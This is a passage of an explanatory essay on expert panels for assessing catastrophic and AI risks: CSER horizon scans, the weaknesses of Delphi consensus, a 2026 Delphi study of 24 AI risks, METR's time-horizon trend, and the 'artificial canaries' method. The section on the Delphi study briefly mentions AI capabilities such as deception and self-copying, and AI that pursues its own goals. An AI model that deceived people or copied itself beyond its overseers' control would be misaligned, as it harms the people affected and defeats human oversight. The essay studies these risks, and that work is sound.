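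CSER's scans avoid this error because panellists do not estimate probabilities. But they use the same combined score as Sutherland's scans, so one panellist may give an issue 500 because it is likely but well known, while another gives it 500 because it is new but implausible.

Wintle and colleagues, who organised the 2017 scan, checked the first-round scores for disagreement. They calculated Kendall's W, which measures how far a whole panel agrees, and Spearman's rho, which compares two panellists at a time. If half a panel ranked the issues in exactly the opposite order to the other half, W would be 0, and a panel that scored at random would also get a value close to 0. Spearman's rho would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 1 for two people in the same half, −1 for two people in opposite halves, and usually near 0 for two people who scored at random.

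The organisers would have to calculate W again after the workshop to see how it affected people's opinions, because the first-round scores were given beforehand. Even then, a large rise in W could mean that people were persuaded by good arguments or that they grew tired of disagreeing with bad ones.

Beard and colleagues describe several ways in which social pressure could distort a Delphi study or a related exercise. Participants may adjust their answers to produce a tidy result, and some may be too stubborn to respond to evidence. A drive for consensus can also erase real differences between cultures. But discussion can also lead people to retreat into political or disciplinary camps and adopt more extreme views. A method that prevents false agreement may not prevent this polarization.

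IDEA addresses part of the criticism. It does not aim for agreement, and the final scoring is private, so a panellist can still vote against the majority after the discussion. But it lacks the anonymity that protects people's arguments in a conventional Delphi, so everyone in the workshop can see who is defending an unpopular position.

This matters most for extreme risks. Beard and colleagues describe unpublished work by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. The experts disputed whether such a disease was possible. Manheim challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them think through what properties it would need. Most then gave useful answers that broadly agreed. One still insisted that it was impossible because public health measures would always stop it. Even then, the experts did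 not want to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations.

The episode suggests that experts may hold back in front of colleagues, and that patient questioning can draw them out. It also shows how hard it is to tell good questioning from pressure, because Manheim's experts moved towards agreement while the person running the exercise was challenging their objections. The lone dissenter's answer was also valuable because it identified the assumption behind the disagreement, which would have been lost if the answers had been averaged.

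One of CSER's two further remedies is to recruit people who differ in profession, culture, experience and prior beliefs, on the theory that agreement between unlike people is stronger evidence. This is sound, because averaging cancels out errors only when people make different ones. But such people are hard to find in this field. Jehn and colleagues found that most research on global catastrophic risk comes from the United States and the UK, and that a small group of authors writes much of it. A panel drawn from that group could agree simply because its members have read the same books.

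CSER's other remedy is to secretly ask some participants to act as devil's advocates, who criticise any emerging consensus or propose issues that go against expected trends. Secrecy helps because people can easily ignore an objection if they know that someone was told to make it. However, the rest of the panel may then give weight to an argument its speaker does not believe. CSER presents the technique as a tip and offers no test of whether it improves the results. The 2017 scan's published procedure does not include devil's advocates.

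These problems matter mainly because readers may not treat the results as opinion. Beard and colleagues examined 66 sources that estimated the likelihood of existential hazards, and all those that discussed AI relied at least partly on subjective judgement. They complain that experts rarely state how uncertain they are, and that audiences seem to respond at least as well to overconfident surveys of a few people as to careful ones. They still rate Delphi and similar methods above individual opinions and simple surveys, and recommend using them more. But while a structured process measures uncertainty, it doesn't remove it. CSER warns that a badly run scan whose results are "uncritically written up as truths" probably does more harm than good.

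The criticism about consensus therefore applies more to conventional Delphi than to CSER's scans, which let panellists disagree to the end. The scans' weakness is that their published results don't show whether an issue had nearly everyone's support or split the panel in half. Kemp and colleagues grouped their 20 issues by when they were likely to matter, instead of ranking them, to avoid a false sense of precision, but a ranking would not have shown the split either. A column giving the range of scores for each issue would show how much the panel disagreed.

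## A 2026 Delphi study of AI risks and the problem of speed

CSER generally avoids asking its panels for probabilities, but a much larger panel has since given them for AI alone in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and most worked in universities or other research organisations. The study treats extreme outcomes very differently from a Sutherland scan, and its dates make it a good test of the complaint that expert panels are too slow for AI.

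The organisers took 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert judged only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people assessed lack of transparency but only 34 assessed environmental harm. For each risk, the expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. Everyone did this twice, once for a "business as usual" scenario with no new safeguards against AI risks and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

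The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November the experts saw charts of the previous answers, along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. 214 people completed all three rounds.

Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing it. These are the five with the highest average severity, where 1 is negligible and 5 is catastrophic:

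| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less |

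"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, which could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

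The organisers did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and adding these figures together would not give it, because a single event could count under several headings. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI would fit both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### Known risks and new ones

Like a Sutherland scan, the study used anonymous judgement and repeated rounds, but its panellists did not propose any of the risks. Saeri and colleagues took those from the catalogue. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) separate techniques that identify risks from techniques that analyse them. They put Delphi in the second group, as a way to estimate how likely something is, and strongly recommend it to AI companies. A Sutherland scan belongs mostly in the first group.

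There is also no sign that they borrowed from Sutherland. Their 54 references include a 1963 paper on RAND's early Delphi experiments but nothing by him. Both methods derive from those experiments, which is enough to explain the resemblance.

A fixed list of risks can include familiar dangers that a horizon scan's novelty rule might exclude. Unlike participants in the 2024 scan of global catastrophic risks, Saeri's panel had to consider AI that pursues its own goals. The panel estimated about a 17% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe, or 9% with mitigations.

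The fixed list worked badly for AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could themselves be harmed. It was one of the 24 risks, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, property and the environment, so the organisers told experts to adapt the scale for human rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and the organisers left the results out of their main charts. A panel that wrote its own issues could have reworded this one.

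Sutherland's organisers usually give issues to people from other subjects, whereas Saeri and colleagues let only self-declared specialists rate severity. Saeri's team acknowledges that such people may be unusually worried about their own field, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, excessive reliance on AI came eighth, but it came 20th by severity. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove that the specialists were biased, but letting only specialists rate severity may well have affected that ranking.

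### What the probabilities reveal and hide

Dividing 100 points among five levels of severity records likelihood and severity separately, which a horizon scan's single score does not. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 0.05 in average severity, so they would be nearly equal in a ranking based on the average. But the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, a difference that someone preparing for the worst case needs to know.

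This answers much of the criticism that panels lose unlikely extremes, although the published percentages are still averages. If half the experts had said 0% and the other half 43%, the result would also have been 21.5%. The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% does not rule out such a split, because it measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of opinion. Adding more experts would narrow the interval even if they disagreed just as much.

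Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The team has published its data, so anyone can examine the disagreement, which is not possible with CSER's published lists.

The organisers first set the financial threshold for "catastrophic" at $10 billion, but testing showed that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They raised it to $100 billion but left a gap in the scale, so a $50 billion loss falls between "severe" and "catastrophic".

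The new threshold is still low. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, and the sum is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, the cost would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster. Such losses would be serious, but most people picture something else when they read that AI has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe.

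Each expert gave one set of percentages covering every kind of harm, so it is impossible to tell which experts were thinking of money and which were thinking of deaths. The study separates likelihood from severity but combines very different kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that an earlier forecasting tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, and its estimates for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The gap between those figures and 21.5% comes partly from the definition and partly from the choice of experts.

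### How quickly the answers go out of date

The study was published in June 2026, nine months after its first round and seven months after its last. The annual conservation scans are quicker after the last round. The panel for the 2016 scan met in September 2015, and Ensia wrote about its list before the end of that year, though the panellists had already spent several months gathering issues.

For AI, even a few months can matter. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress with a measure called the time horizon, which it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon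 therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, which is usually much less.

According to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year and nearly sixfold in the nine months that Saeri and colleagues needed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an earlier estimate of one doubling every seven months since 2019, which would mean little more than a threefold rise in a year.

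The growth rate looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the human testers needed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If it is within 10% of 3.6 months, time horizons grow between eightfold and thirteenfold in a year. The horizons are less certain than the growth rate, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

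At least one forecast in the Delphi study already looks dated. A panellist suggested that by 2030 models might complete engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours on their own, making sustained cyberattacks on infrastructure possible. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours at a success rate of one in two. If the trend continues, models will reach 40 hours about two months later and 80 hours before the middle of 2027. The panellist may have had in mind messier work or a higher success rate, so the forecast isn't necessarily wrong by three years. But an expert who relied on it when judging severity would have good reason to answer again.

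Other findings will last longer. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmark scores with AI companies' internal figures. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizon for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

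A tenfold rise in the horizon does not make a catastrophe ten times as likely, since defences can improve too. The panel's estimates for cyberattacks probably age fastest, because they depend directly on what models can do with software. The panel also judged that users and the public are most exposed to AI risks, while developers and governments are most responsible for addressing them. Exposure and responsibility depend on laws and markets, which change more slowly than models' abilities. Saeri and colleagues say that more data would not settle whether the companies that supply computing power should share the responsibility, which is largely a moral question.

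### Publishing sooner and asking again

The simplest remedy is to publish faster. If the organisers had released their main figures in December 2025, the oldest answers would have been three months old instead of nine. Dropping one of the rounds would have saved only about a month.

The International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has shortened its cycle in a different way, by publishing shorter updates between full editions. The full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026, and the two updates in October and November 2025. The updates show that a large group of experts can publish more than once a year, but because they review research rather than poll a panel, they don't show that a Delphi study could do the same.

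Saeri and colleagues suggest questioning experts repeatedly as AI develops. Their survey already filled in each person's earlier answers, which would make updates quick to complete. Keeping the panel together would be harder, since it lost 21% of its members over three rounds. If four quarterly updates each lost the same share, the panel would shrink from 272 people to about 104, and the group judging environmental harm from 34 to about 13, just above the organisers' minimum of ten. New recruits could fill the gaps, but then a change in the average might come from the change in members.

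### Watching for warning signs

Another approach is to do the slow work in advance. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose choosing a major development in AI and working out which earlier advances would signal that it was close. Whittlestone was then at CSER. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, and the method has three steps:

1. Experts list the milestones on the way to the development. They answer only from what they know, so a machine-learning researcher describes the limits of current methods and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack.
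2. The group draws a map of the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B possible.
3. The group picks out the milestones that lead to many others, or that block the only route to an important one. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone use election manipulation as an example. People who run online influence campaigns might report that voters stop chatting once they realise they are talking to a bot. Bots with better language skills would then make manipulation cheaper, and experts could map which skills matter most. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest that sentiment analysis, detecting the feelings expressed in a text, might be a canary. Regulators could track progress in it, partly with software that flags new publications.

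This is a form of issue-centred scanning, and once the map exists, checking a canary doesn't require a new panel. But Cremer and Whittlestone offered a prototype and worked out the examples largely themselves, so they did not show that a panel of experts would choose the right canaries. A warning may also leave little time to act. Fluent chatbots became widely available less than two years after the article appeared, removing the obstacle in its example.

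METR takes at least one to two weeks to test one model, which gives an idea of how fast monitoring can be. Monitoring also needs maintenance. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it had to add longer tasks for the November update.

### Using AI to scan

AI could also speed up the scanning itself. In *Reporting the use of AI in horizon scanning* (2026), O'Keefe, Eastaugh and Marshall describe efforts to automate the most laborious stages, such as collecting material from many sources and screening it. They found no guidance specific to AI in horizon scanning, so they drew on 14 documents, mainly from UK health and research bodies, government and publishers. From these they compiled a list of 46 things that scanners should report, including details of the AI system, the reasons for using it, how it processed the data and how people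 checked its output. The list reflects their own judgement, and they say it still needs validating. Reports that followed it would help readers find mistakes, but wouldn't show whether AI had picked good issues.

The best reason for doubt comes from METR's tests of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their rapid progress in coding and mathematics comes largely from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. A computer can't check a horizon scan that way, and the conservationists waited ten years to grade their first one. This evidence is indirect, because designing a test differs from spotting an emerging risk, but it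 suggests that AI will help more with the reading than with choosing the issues.

AI can also influence a panel by summarising experts' comments, as language models did between rounds of Saeri and colleagues' study. One summary, on AI that pursues its own goals, included the phrase "skepticism dominates" about pragmatic mitigations. Panellists could check this against the comments, which appeared underneath, but busy people may read only the summary. A slanted summary could push the whole panel in the same direction, which one expert's slanted comment is less likely to do. The organisers disclosed this use of AI and reviewed the output. They also used language models to help with analysis code and editing, but publication still took seven months.
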